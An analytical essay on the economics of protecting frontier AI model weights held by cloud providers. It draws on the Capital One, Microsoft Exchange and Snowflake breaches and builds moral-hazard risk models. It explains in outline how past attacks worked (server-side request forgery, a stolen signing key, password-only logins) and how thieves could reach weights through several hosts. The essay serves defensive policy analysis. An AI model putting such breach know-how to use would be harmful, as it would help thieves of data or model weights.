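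Thompson used server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into sending a request that an outsider could not send directly. Amazon's rented machines have an internal service that gives programs temporary credentials for reading stored files. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let Thompson obtain the firewall's credentials from this service. According to *Lessons learned* (Poston, 2019), the bank had also given the firewall permission to read every stored file.

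Capital One could have prevented the theft by configuring the firewall properly or limiting the firewall's permissions. Amazon could have made its credentials service harder to trick. In a letter quoted by SecureWorld, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote that Google had built in mandatory protection against such attacks in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017. The senators argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. American Banker's *Senators ask FTC to probe Amazon actions in Capital One breach* reported that they also released an August 2018 email that appeared to warn Amazon, and a reply in which the company promised to look into the problem.

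Amazon blamed Capital One's errors. According to PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*, it said that the forged request was only one of many steps and that the thief could have used other methods. That may be true, since the firewall's permissions were dangerous however a thief obtained them. But Amazon evidently thought another layer was worth having, because it released one that November. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that under the new version, a program must first get a secret token, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on, before it can get credentials. Amazon still called the old version "fully secure" and left it on, so customers had to turn it off to get the full benefit.

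The bank's own problems went well beyond one firewall. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, found that Capital One had moved to the cloud without an effective risk assessment. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to hold managers to account for some of those the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order barred the bank from making a major technology change before sending the regulator a risk assessment.

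Capital One also paid an $80 million penalty to the US Treasury (OCC, 2020). This resembles the contracts in which a company pays an outsider after a breach, but here the customer paid, and the penalty did not change Amazon's incentives.

A settlement with the people whose data Thompson took cost another $190 million. MLex's *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement* (2022) reported that Capital One had to pay it, but Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, states that Capital One and Amazon did not disclose the split and assumes equal shares. A court filing quoted in American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million* describes an agreement between the plaintiffs and Capital One, which supports MLex's account. Amazon paid none of the $270 million in penalties and settlement if MLex is right, and 35% if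 the companies split the settlement equally.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's Exchange Online service. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and outside security experts.

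The hackers had stolen a signing key that Microsoft used to mark login tokens as genuine, so they could forge tokens that Microsoft's servers would accept. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major outage linked to replacing keys manually, and it had no alarm to tell staff that a key was too old. A separate software error allowed the consumer key to open business and government mailboxes too.

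Microsoft could have prevented this, but its customers could not. The Board found that other large cloud companies had precautions that Microsoft lacked. Google had redesigned its login system after hackers broke into the company in 2009, and it kept a record of many of the tokens it issued so it could recognise forgeries. Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys, which limits the damage from a stolen key.

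The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule that raised an alarm when a program read mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alarm and contacted Microsoft the same day. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence.

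The Commerce Department did not have that licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. When it asked for the earlier logs, Microsoft could not provide them in full because it had not collected that data for customers without the licence. British victims also lacked the logs, so the UK's cyber security agency could not check Microsoft's account of what had happened earlier.

One customer's alarm revealed thefts from 21 other organisations. This is Varian's best-shot case, in which only the highest effort counts, so customers have a reason to rely on one another. Suppose that monitoring costs a customer 30 and an early warning is worth 10 to each of 22 customers. The warning is worth 220 in total, but no customer would spend 30 on monitoring to gain 10. Charging extra for security logs makes this problem worse. The Board wanted providers to include these logs in their basic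 service and noted that Microsoft had charged for them "until recently".

The investigation also tests an assumption behind the contracts of Hui and colleagues, that investigators can reconstruct a company's security effort after a breach. The Board established a good deal about what Microsoft had neglected. But Microsoft pursued 46 theories about how the hackers had obtained the key and, nine months after discovering the intrusion, still didn't know which was right. In September 2023, it had published a probable explanation, but soon realised it had no evidence for it. It corrected the statement the following March, after repeated questions from the Board. These findings could have been used to enforce a contract that penalised Microsoft for keeping old keys in use, but not one that required proof of how the hackers got in.

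Most of the harm fell on Microsoft's customers. A diplomat's stolen emails would be hard to price, and Microsoft's standard terms exclude liability for many kinds of loss. The company replaced its keys, improved its monitoring and began a wider security programme. Joyce (2024), who served on the panel, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft was making a significant effort to improve its basic security. However, in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had broken into its corporate email.

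The Board was dissolved in early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, which wants Congress to re-establish it with the power to demand evidence. If a state stole model weights from a cloud company today, the Board could not investigate which company had failed.

### Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts and copied data belonging to AT&T, Ticketmaster, Santander and others. Mandiant, a security company that helped investigate, reported that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. Mandiant traced every case it handled to customers' stolen passwords. Malware had collected many of these from the computers of employees or contractors, in some cases years earlier. Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals had broken into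 Snowflake's own systems.

The accounts the thieves entered required only a password. Snowflake offered a second login step, such as approval on a phone, but did not require it. Until July 2024, customers' administrators had no simple way to impose it on all their users. Customers could have changed old passwords, and Snowflake could have refused password-only logins. This case closely matches Hui and colleagues' example of a login protection that fails because the client never switches it on.

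Snowflake could see some of its customers' effort, because it knew who used the second step. It could have made the step a condition of service, just as the threshold contract makes compensation depend on the client's effort. After the thefts, it did something similar by requiring the second step by default for people with passwords in new accounts.

Snowflake's customers bore much of the cost. AT&T agreed to pay $177 million to settle lawsuits over two breaches, including $28 million for the theft from its Snowflake account. People whose data was stolen also sued Snowflake.

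### Neglect, error and confusion

Only some of these failures fit the moral hazard models. The next table gives the most likely explanation for each, although the evidence about motives is limited.

| Failure | Likeliest explanation | Fit with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One misconfigures its firewall | Honest error or lack of skill | Poor |
| Capital One's board responds weakly to auditors | Underinvestment | Weak, since the bank bore most of the loss |
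| Amazon's credentials service lacks built-in protection | Underinvestment, or a wish not to disrupt customers' software | Partial, since outsiders could see the gap |
| Microsoft stops replacing consumer keys | Underinvestment | Good |
| Microsoft's mail service accepts the wrong kind of key | Honest error | Poor |
| Snowflake's customers leave stolen passwords unchanged | Neglect or lack of skill | Weak |
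| Neither Snowflake nor its customers insist on a second login step | Confusion over duties, or reliance on the other side | Partial |

Microsoft's decision about its keys comes closest to the theory. The company avoided more outages, while much of the added risk fell on customers who had no part in the decision. But low liability cannot fully explain the decision, because Google and Amazon limit their liability in similar ways and had better protection against this attack. The Board blamed Microsoft's corporate culture. Google's experience of being hacked may have influenced its security more than its contract terms did.

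Effort and error are also hard to separate. Microsoft accepted the wrong key by mistake, but a company with more to lose might have tested its login software more thoroughly and caught the error. The same is true of Capital One's firewall. Moral hazard can therefore contribute to a breach that looks like an accident, but a record of accidents does not show how much it contributed.

### Suppliers of AI developers

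In November 2025, an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The attack did not reach any model weights. OpenAI said the data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or conversations with its models. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel. A developer cannot replace a data centre as quickly as it can replace a supplier of website statistics.

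Failures at a large host may be harder to learn about. The Atlantic Council criticises how Oracle, one of OpenAI's hosts, communicated about a security incident in 2025, and uses the case to show that companies can refuse to acknowledge incidents when no rule requires them to.

The two leaks of leading models' weights that RAND cites happened after the developers had deliberately given other people a copy, and neither came through a cloud provider's defences. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy online. Mistral had given a customer early access, and its chief executive blamed one of that customer's employees for the leak. These are also problems of shared custody, but we can learn little from them about guards, firmware or a provider's login system.

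### The warranty experiment

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers set the incentives and can observe each choice. Coricelli and Luini tested with students at the University of Siena how a warranty affects the care people take of a product.

In the main experiment, three students at a time bid for a product that could be high or low quality. After the sale, the buyer learned its quality and chose in each period whether to pay for good maintenance. A high-quality product could last ten periods with good maintenance and eight without it, while a low-quality one could last seven with it and five without. The warranty covered zero, two, three or five periods and refunded the purchase price if the product broke in that time.

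| Product | Buyers choosing good maintenance with a warranty | Without a warranty |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 84% | 80% |
| Low quality | 63% | 83% |

The 20-point drop for bad products looks like moral hazard but could be due to chance. In the study's regression, the warranty's estimated effect on maintenance was negative but not statistically significant (−0.56, standard error 0.67, p = 0.40). That estimate is compatible with anything from a large fall in the odds of good maintenance to a doubling of them. The regression also assumed that a warranty has the same effect on good and bad products, so it did not separately test the drop for bad products.

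Buyers took good care of high-quality products 82% of the time and of low-quality ones 67% of the time. Coricelli and Luini concluded that quality and care are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is high, as in the either-failure form. The difference in care was statistically significant by itself, but not after they added the warranty and the number of rounds to the regression.

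No student chose the product's quality, so the experiment tested only the buyer's side of double moral hazard. Buyers also learned the quality before they chose how much care to take, whereas a developer usually has to decide how much to spend on security without knowing how good its provider's security is.

### Talking to the other player

Laboratory studies of weakest-link games, in which only the lowest effort counts, provide better evidence about two people who must match each other's effort. In the experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, large groups did badly, but 12 of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached the highest common effort.

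Communication can also help people coordinate. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues gave pairs of players a choice between a safe option and one that paid more if both chose it. Without messages, experienced players almost always chose the safe option. When one player could send a nonbinding message announcing a plan, about half of the pairs reached the better outcome, and when both could, nearly all did. Blume and Ortmann (2007) found that messages also improved coordination in weakest-link games with nine players.

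This is encouraging for cases where each company wants to upgrade if the other will, so that either both upgrade or neither does. A developer and its host have a lasting relationship and can talk as much as they like. Messages should help less when a company gains by secretly doing less than it promised, as in the separate-parts form.

Players in these experiments also see the result of every round, so they learn whether their partner did enough. Developers and cloud providers get much weaker feedback about each other's security. Suppose a developer in the separate-parts example makes an effort of 0.3 and thinks the provider's effort is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.15. The chance of a year without a breach is 58% if the provider's effort is 0.3 and 53.5% if it is 0.15. After one year without a breach, the developer should be only 52% confident that the provider's effort is 0.3, and after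 ten such years only 69%. It learns even less if some thefts go undiscovered.

### Restaurants and franchises

Franchising offers evidence from real businesses. In *Agency Theory and Franchising* (1992), Lafontaine compared several explanations of franchise contracts using data on 548 American franchisors in 1986. Double moral hazard fitted the data best, although it explained the extent of franchising better than the terms of contracts. The study relied on indirect measures of how much each side's effort mattered, so it shows that companies choose arrangements the theory can explain, but not how much effort either side held back.

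*Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) came closer to measuring effort by using official inspections of restaurants in Los Angeles County. Chain restaurants were generally cleaner than independent ones, but franchised branches tended to be less clean than chain-owned branches. The theory predicts the franchise result because a franchisee bears the full cost of cleaning its own kitchen but shares the benefit of a good reputation with the rest of the chain.

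Hygiene improved after the county made restaurants display their inspection grades. A public grade for data-centre security might likewise give a provider a stronger reputational incentive, though an inspector can judge a kitchen far more easily than defences against an intelligence service. The comparison also covers only the franchisee's effort, so it does not show whether the chains did too little to support their brands.

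### Moving to the cloud

Comparing breach rates before and after companies move to the cloud is one way to test shared security, but the results are easy to misread. Companies often replace old software when they move, so fewer breaches afterwards might have nothing to do with the new host. Careful companies may also be more or less likely to move than careless ones.

Changes in detection can make a move to the cloud look harmful when it actually reduced breaches. Suppose a group of companies suffers ten breaches a year on its own computers and discovers 40% of them. In the cloud it suffers six but, with better logs, discovers 80%. The number of known breaches rises from 4 to 4.8, although the companies are safer. A sound study would need a comparison group of similar companies that did not move to the cloud, and some way to find breaches that the victims missed.

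Security settings are easier to measure. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has tracked how many of Amazon's rented machines enforce the safer credentials service introduced after the Capital One theft. The share rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, according to Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*. It had reached about half by 2025, according to Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, which used data from thousands of organisations.

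Six years after Amazon offered the protection, half of the machines in Datadog's data still didn't enforce it. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* explains that Microsoft's and Google's clouds enforce similar protection by default, whereas Amazon's customers historically had to turn it on for each machine. Moral hazard is a poor explanation for the customers' delay, since they bear most of the loss from a theft. They may not have known about the setting, or may have feared that it would break old programs. Changing a provider's default can sometimes improve security more than changing the customer's share of the loss by contract.

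These figures describe organisations in Datadog's data, which may differ from others, and they do not measure breaches. A frontier developer with its own security engineers is less likely to overlook such a setting, but it might depend on a smaller supplier that overlooks it.

### From customer records to model weights

The payments in these cases are little guide to who would pay if model weights were stolen. Capital One and AT&T faced lawsuits from people whose personal data was stolen, and Capital One also answered to a bank regulator. Model weights need not contain anyone's account details. The main losers could be the developer and people later harmed by the model, who might never be able to trace the harm to the theft.

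A thief can profit from part of a customer database, and a few thousand emails can be valuable to a spy, but an incomplete set of model weights may be of little use. However, a developer cannot reissue stolen weights the way a bank can replace a card number.

Known breaches are also a biased sample because they underrepresent quiet thefts, the kind a state copying weights would attempt. Thompson boasted, the Snowflake thieves tried to extort money, and the State Department happened to have both the right log and staff who investigated an alarm. If victims discover 80% of ten noisy thefts and 10% of ten quiet ones, the public record will contain eight noisy thefts and one quiet one. Quiet thefts will then seem to make up a ninth of the total when they are half.

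## Whether a single owner would defend the weights better

If one company owned both the model and the computers, it would bear the whole private loss from a theft, so in the running example it would choose the first-best efforts. The breach risk in the either-failure form would be 38.4%, compared with 54.6% if a developer and a provider split the loss equally. With separate parts, the figures are 42% and 51%.

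This comparison assumes that the single owner is as good at security as a cloud company and that its staff never cut corners. It also leaves out harm to outsiders and the number of companies that hold a copy. Changing these assumptions can shrink, increase or eliminate the single owner's advantage.

### What one owner can do that two companies cannot

A single owner that both develops and hosts the model can order everyone who guards the weights to meet the same standard. If a defence works only once both the development and hosting sides have upgraded, the owner doesn't have to guess whether another company will upgrade. Its analysts can compare the traffic leaving the data centre with the transfers its engineers expect. If they discover an old theft, neither side owes the other any money.

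Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, compared a firm to a small island economy in which whoever owns the assets sets the rules for everyone who works with them. Suppose a cloud company pays its technicians a bonus for keeping computers running but nothing extra for challenging strangers. A developer that rents the computers cannot change that bonus, but it could if it owned them. In one of Holmstrom's models, a firm wants something made by another firm's worker but can't see or change the worker's pay. The worker's effort may be so badly misdirected that the firm has to do without the product or try to buy the asset used to make it.

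Holmstrom also discusses a theory by Hart and Moore, which implies that assets should have the same owner if they are worthless apart. Model weights and chips don't quite meet that condition, because the developer can run its model on other chips and the provider can rent its chips to someone else. But the theory also predicts that each side will favour investments that are useful outside the relationship. A provider would prefer security features that it can sell to every customer over extra guards at a site with one tenant.

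Single ownership does not solve the problem of secret thefts. If the owner discovers only half of all thefts and the others do it no harm, its effort on each side in the either-failure example falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the risk rises to 54.6%. Two companies that split the loss equally but discover every theft face the same risk. If they also missed half of the thefts, their risk would be almost 59%.

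### Whether a provider could be cheap enough

A cloud company may be better at security than a developer that builds its own data centres. To see how much better it would have to be, let c_C be the provider's unit cost in the either-failure example and keep the developer's at 100. If the two split the loss equally, their efforts satisfy

30 × q_C = 100 × q_D²

30 × q_D = c_C × q_C²

Multiplying these together and simplifying gives

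q_D × q_C = 9 / c_C

A single owner with a unit cost of 100 makes an effort of 0.6 on each side, which gives a product of 0.36 and a risk of 38.4%. To match this despite the divided loss, the two companies need a provider four times as efficient as the single owner, with a unit cost c_C of 25. The provider then makes an effort of about 0.76 and the developer about 0.48. If the provider is only twice as efficient as the single owner, the risk is 49.2%.

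The required advantage is smaller when the defences combine differently. When every form uses the cubic cost function, a unit cost of about 30 is enough with separate parts, and about 45 is enough if the thief must get past both companies.

The unit cost the provider needs also depends on the contract and on what a theft would cost its business. In the either-failure example, its unit cost would have to fall below 5 if it pays only 5% of the loss and has nothing else at stake. If it pays no compensation but a theft would cost its business 50, a unit cost of 50 is enough.

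No published study measures the gap in costs, but some defences clearly get cheaper with scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes Amazon's statements that its Nitro System protects AI machines throughout its cloud and that its automated systems deal with millions of threats a day. Amazon can design such a system once and use it for every customer, whereas a developer with its own data centres would have to pay for the whole design itself. A fourfold cost advantage is easy to believe for this kind of work.

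A unit cost of 25 is harder to believe for guards, escorts and the vetting of technicians, because a site with one tenant needs about as many guards whoever owns it. Suppose the single owner spends half of its security budget on work a provider can share among customers and half on work at the site. If the provider does the shared work at a tenth of the cost and the site work at the same cost, its unit cost is 55 and the risk is 50.2%. Even if the shared work cost the provider nothing, its unit cost would fall to 25 only if site work made up a quarter or less of the single owner's security budget.

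The answer also depends on who the single owner is. Google runs one of the largest clouds, so Amazon probably has no great advantage over it. A young developer is at more of a disadvantage. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the team had once been two people working part time. By the time of the talk it had a few dozen. In 2022, Anthropic could hardly have built and guarded its own data centres as well as Amazon did. It could now afford a much larger team, though that team would still need years to gain Amazon's experience.

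Some providers may be worse at security than the developers they serve. If a new cloud company had twice the developer's unit cost, the risk under equal sharing would be 57.3%.

### Hidden effort inside one company

A single owner still has to get its employees to do the work. Ferrall and Shearer (1999), in *Incentives and Transactions Costs Within the Firm*, used payroll records to estimate how much this problem cost a copper mine that paid teams bonuses based on their production. They compared the mine's profits under this system with those it could have made if the employer had known everything about its workers' effort and conditions.

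Half of the shortfall arose because the mine could not observe workers' effort. Within that half, weak incentives cost about as much as exposing workers to risk. The other half arose because the bonus system was simpler than the best contract the mine could have based on what it did observe. The study doesn't show how large either loss would be in a security team, where results are much harder to measure than tonnes of ore.

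Employees may also fake the results that their bosses measure. Suppose a company rewards its data-centre staff for the number of servers that pass inspection. They can secure the servers properly, or they can tidy up only the ones that the inspector is likely to visit. In Holmstrom's simplest model of this, faking costs λ times as much as the same amount of real work. A stronger reward produces more of both, so the best reward is a compromise. It gets the company only a fraction

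λ / (1 + λ)

of the effort it would want if nobody could fake. If faking is as costly as real work, the company gets half of that effort. If it is four times as costly, the company gets 80%.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the single owner's staff in the either-failure example act as if the company bore only 80% of its loss. Their effort on each side falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and the risk rises from 38.4% to 46.2%. If they act as if the company bore only half of its loss, the risk is 54.6%, and the single owner does no better than two companies that split the loss.

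But a separate developer and provider have employees too. If employees at all the companies act as if their employer's loss were only 80% of its actual size, the risk is 46.2% with a single owner and 56.5% when the two are separate. Employee shirking therefore favours split hosting only if it is worse in the combined company.

A single owner might defend the weights worse because the combined company would be larger. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) models a manager who sees only a team's total output, which depends partly on luck, and punishes everyone if it falls below a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough to catch one shirker, but then the manager also punishes many teams that worked hard and were unlucky. The larger the team, the harder it is to tell one person's slacking from everybody's good and bad luck.

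Suppose slacking lowers a worker's output by one unit and luck typically changes it by about the same amount. If the manager accepts a 10% chance of punishing an honest team, the test detects a shirker who works alone 39% of the time. In a team of 100, it detects a single shirker only 12% of the time, barely above the 10% rate for honest teams. Rasmusen and Zenger conclude that large teams have to accept less effort and ability, or test and monitor people directly. They found support for this in a 1979 survey of American workers.

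A large company could try to avoid the problem by rewarding each division separately. Rasmusen and Zenger doubt that this usually works, because one division's results depend on what the others do. Similarly, if a thief steals the weights and investigators can't tell how, the chief executive doesn't know whether to blame the cloud division or the people who trained the model.

A single owner can inspect both divisions directly, without anyone's permission. It can also change its employees' priorities by changing how it rewards them. Holmstrom explains that when one task is hard to measure, a company should also weaken the rewards for easily measured tasks, because otherwise employees will neglect the first. In an AI company, it is easier to see whether a model is released on time than whether its weights are safe. An owner could therefore reduce its rewards for speed, though a company racing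 its competitors may not want to.

Employees' hidden effort therefore weakens the case for a single owner somewhat, but probably doesn't overturn it. With equal costs and an equal split of the loss, the case would be overturned only if the single owner's staff responded to their employer's loss half as strongly as the separate companies' staff responded to theirs.

### Harm to everyone else

A state could use stolen weights to attack hospitals, banks or other governments, and neither the developer nor the provider would bear most of that loss. A single owner has no more reason to prevent such harm than two separate companies do.

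Suppose the 100 in the separate-parts example is the total harm from a theft, and the companies bear only 10 of it. The best effort for society is 0.3 on each side. A single owner makes an effort of 0.03 on each side, a tenth of the best level. Two companies that split the 10 equally each make an effort of 0.015, a twentieth of the best level.

| Who chooses the efforts | Effort on each side | Breach risk |
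|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | 0.30 | 42.0% |
| A single owner | 0.03 | 58.2% |
| Two companies that split the private loss | 0.015 | 59.1% |

Merging the two companies lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, out of a possible 17. In the either-failure form, the merger closes less than 1% of the gap. A law that raised the two companies' combined share of the harm from a tenth to a fifth would achieve as much as the merger.

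Nobody knows what share of the harm companies would bear, and one tenth is only an example. But people who have worked on the problem agree that private incentives fall well short. In his 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that these incentives might get companies to the third of RAND's five security levels, and some to the fourth, but were very unlikely to get any to the fifth. He thought the fifth might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that this was not a careful estimate.

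Competition makes it harder for one company to act alone. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of companies' safety claims, argues that only the fifth level would give real assurance. But it advises even a safety-focused company against adopting that level alone, partly because less careful rivals would rush it. That advice applies equally to a company that owns its data centres.

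Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the leading developers could do much more and that the government should require it. Researchers at RAND have outlined several forms that outside pressure could take. The government could authorise developers for federal use, or an industry group could certify companies that meet its standards. Under a looser arrangement, companies would regulate themselves and the government would contribute intelligence and technical expertise.

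Existing rules mostly address the developer, even when another company owns the computers. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain how they secure unreleased weights. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise adequate protection for their models and "their physical infrastructure". A developer that rents computers can keep that promise only if its provider cooperates, because the provider owns much of the infrastructure. A single owner would be easier to regulate, because a regulator could inspect the whole system and hold one company responsible for any failure.

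### More hosts, more routes

The examples so far have compared the single owner with a developer that uses one provider. Anthropic and OpenAI each use several.

Suppose a state tries to steal the weights from every company that has a copy, and each company's defence, including the developer's, has an independent 90% chance of holding. The probability of an attack is still 60%.

| Number of providers | Breach risk |
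|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% |
| 2 | 16.3% |
| 4 | 24.6% |
| 7 | 34.2% |

With four providers instead of one, each would have to cut its chance of failure from 10% to about 2.6% to keep the overall risk at 11.4%. Anthropic has signed contracts for capacity with at least seven suppliers, although some of it is not yet running.

Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its providers. If so, the weights can be no more secure than the weakest provider.

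A single owner also keeps copies in many buildings, so it doesn't avoid this problem entirely. But its buildings usually share the same software and rules, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them, and a thief who fails at one gains little from trying another. Several providers give the thief more chances because their software, chips and hiring practices differ. This variety helps against power cuts and software crashes, since the developer needs only one working host, but it makes theft easier because the thief needs to breach only one.

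Extra hosts can also weaken each provider's incentives. If a copy of the weights turns up abroad, investigators may not be able to tell which host lost it. A provider that expects to share the blame equally with three others will act as if its own loss from a theft were a quarter as large.

In his talk, Ladish used the F-35 fighter aircraft as an example of the danger. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, and many companies worked on it. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies and used that access to reach others. The American government had strong reasons to protect the plans, but it could not make up for its suppliers' weak security.

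*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. They used the model, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights.

A developer can limit the damage by treating its hosts differently, for example by keeping its newest model with the provider it trusts most and running older ones elsewhere. But then it cannot use all of its computers for the model that customers want most.

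### Developers that own and developers that rent

If single ownership made a large difference in practice, Google, Meta and xAI should protect their weights better than Anthropic and OpenAI do. The companies' published promises show little evidence of this. The table summarises the policies that METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Computers | What the policy said about protecting weights |
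|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Owns | Recommends RAND's second level for several dangerous capabilities and the third or fourth for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta | Owns most | Limits access to a small group for the riskiest models, with protection as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| xAI | Owns | Has protection sufficient against "a motivated non-state actor" |
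| Anthropic | Rents | Aims to stop most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, but not states that use novel methods |
| OpenAI | Rents | Requires practices such as access controls, layered defences and audits for highly capable models |

Only Google's policy mentions the fourth level, and it adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, Google recommended only the second level, which should stop opportunistic professional hackers. Anthropic promised protection against stronger attackers.

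Microsoft and Amazon, which make their own models and also host other companies' models, published policies too. Microsoft promised to protect its own high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Amazon's policy applies when "an Amazon model" becomes dangerous. Neither commitment, as METR quotes it, covers tenants' models. Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would stay protected in a partner's data centre, which a company that owns all of its computers would not need to do.

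Promises are a poor measure of effort, though. METR's collection also includes G42, an Emirati company whose highest security level is meant to withstand concerted attempts by state-backed thieves. Describing such a level takes little effort. Companies have also changed their policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic's old policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The four are split evenly between companies that mostly rent their computers and companies that mostly own them.

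Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, which ranks both developers that rent, Anthropic (C+) and OpenAI (C), above all three owners, Google DeepMind (C), Meta (D+) and xAI (F). But none of its 37 indicators is specifically about the security of weights. The grades depend on factors such as testing, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, so they cannot show which company's weights are safest.

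The outside assessments that do concern weights leave out the owners. RAND's low ratings, reported by the Financial Times, cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic objected that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, as Faisal relates. Nobody has published a similar rating for Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic believes the owners cannot stop the most capable state attackers either, but it is not a neutral judge of its competitors and may not know much about their defences.

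Even a complete set of ratings would be hard to interpret. Google has run large data centres for decades and strengthened its security after the 2009 break-in. It also has email, search records and advertising data to protect. If its model weights turned out to be unusually safe, any of these could be the reason. xAI is a young company, and a poor rating might reflect the hurry in which it built its first large data centre. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so it has fewer secrets to guard.

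A comparison within one company would be more informative. Google guards its own Gemini models and also hosts Claude, with much the same skill, staff and chips. If it protected Gemini more carefully than Claude, for instance by watching technicians more closely, moral hazard would be the likely explanation. An auditor with access to both could check. Researchers could also follow a developer that moves its models from rented computers to its own, though its security would probably change for other reasons at the same time.

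### When each arrangement is safer

The evidence does not settle the question, so the answer depends on which assumptions fit a particular developer. The next table starts from the either-failure example and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

| Change | Risk with split hosting | Risk with a single owner |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, equal split of the loss, nothing else at stake for the provider | 54.6% | 38.4% |
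| Provider pays nothing but would lose 50 of its own | 49.2% | 38.4% |
| Provider works at half the cost | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Single owner's staff act on only 80% of its loss | 38.4% | 46.2% |
| Developer adds a second, equally well-guarded provider | 47.0% | 46.2% |

The provider's own loss and its lower costs together make split hosting as safe as a single owner, although neither would be enough alone. Split hosting is safer in the fourth row, but the assumption there that staff at the two separate companies never shirk favors split hosting. In the last row, every company's effort is fixed, and one extra copy is enough to make the single owner slightly safer again.

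Split hosting is most likely to be safer when a young developer with a small security team uses one experienced provider that has a reputation to lose, and when most of the security work can be shared among many customers. A single owner is more likely to be safer if it already runs a large cloud, because it gives up little skill by doing everything itself. Single ownership also looks better when the alternative is to spread copies among many hosts, some of them new to the business.

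If outsiders bear nearly all of the harm, the choice between split and single ownership matters much less. Either way, the companies would need a reason to protect people who are not their customers, and owning the computers does not give them one.
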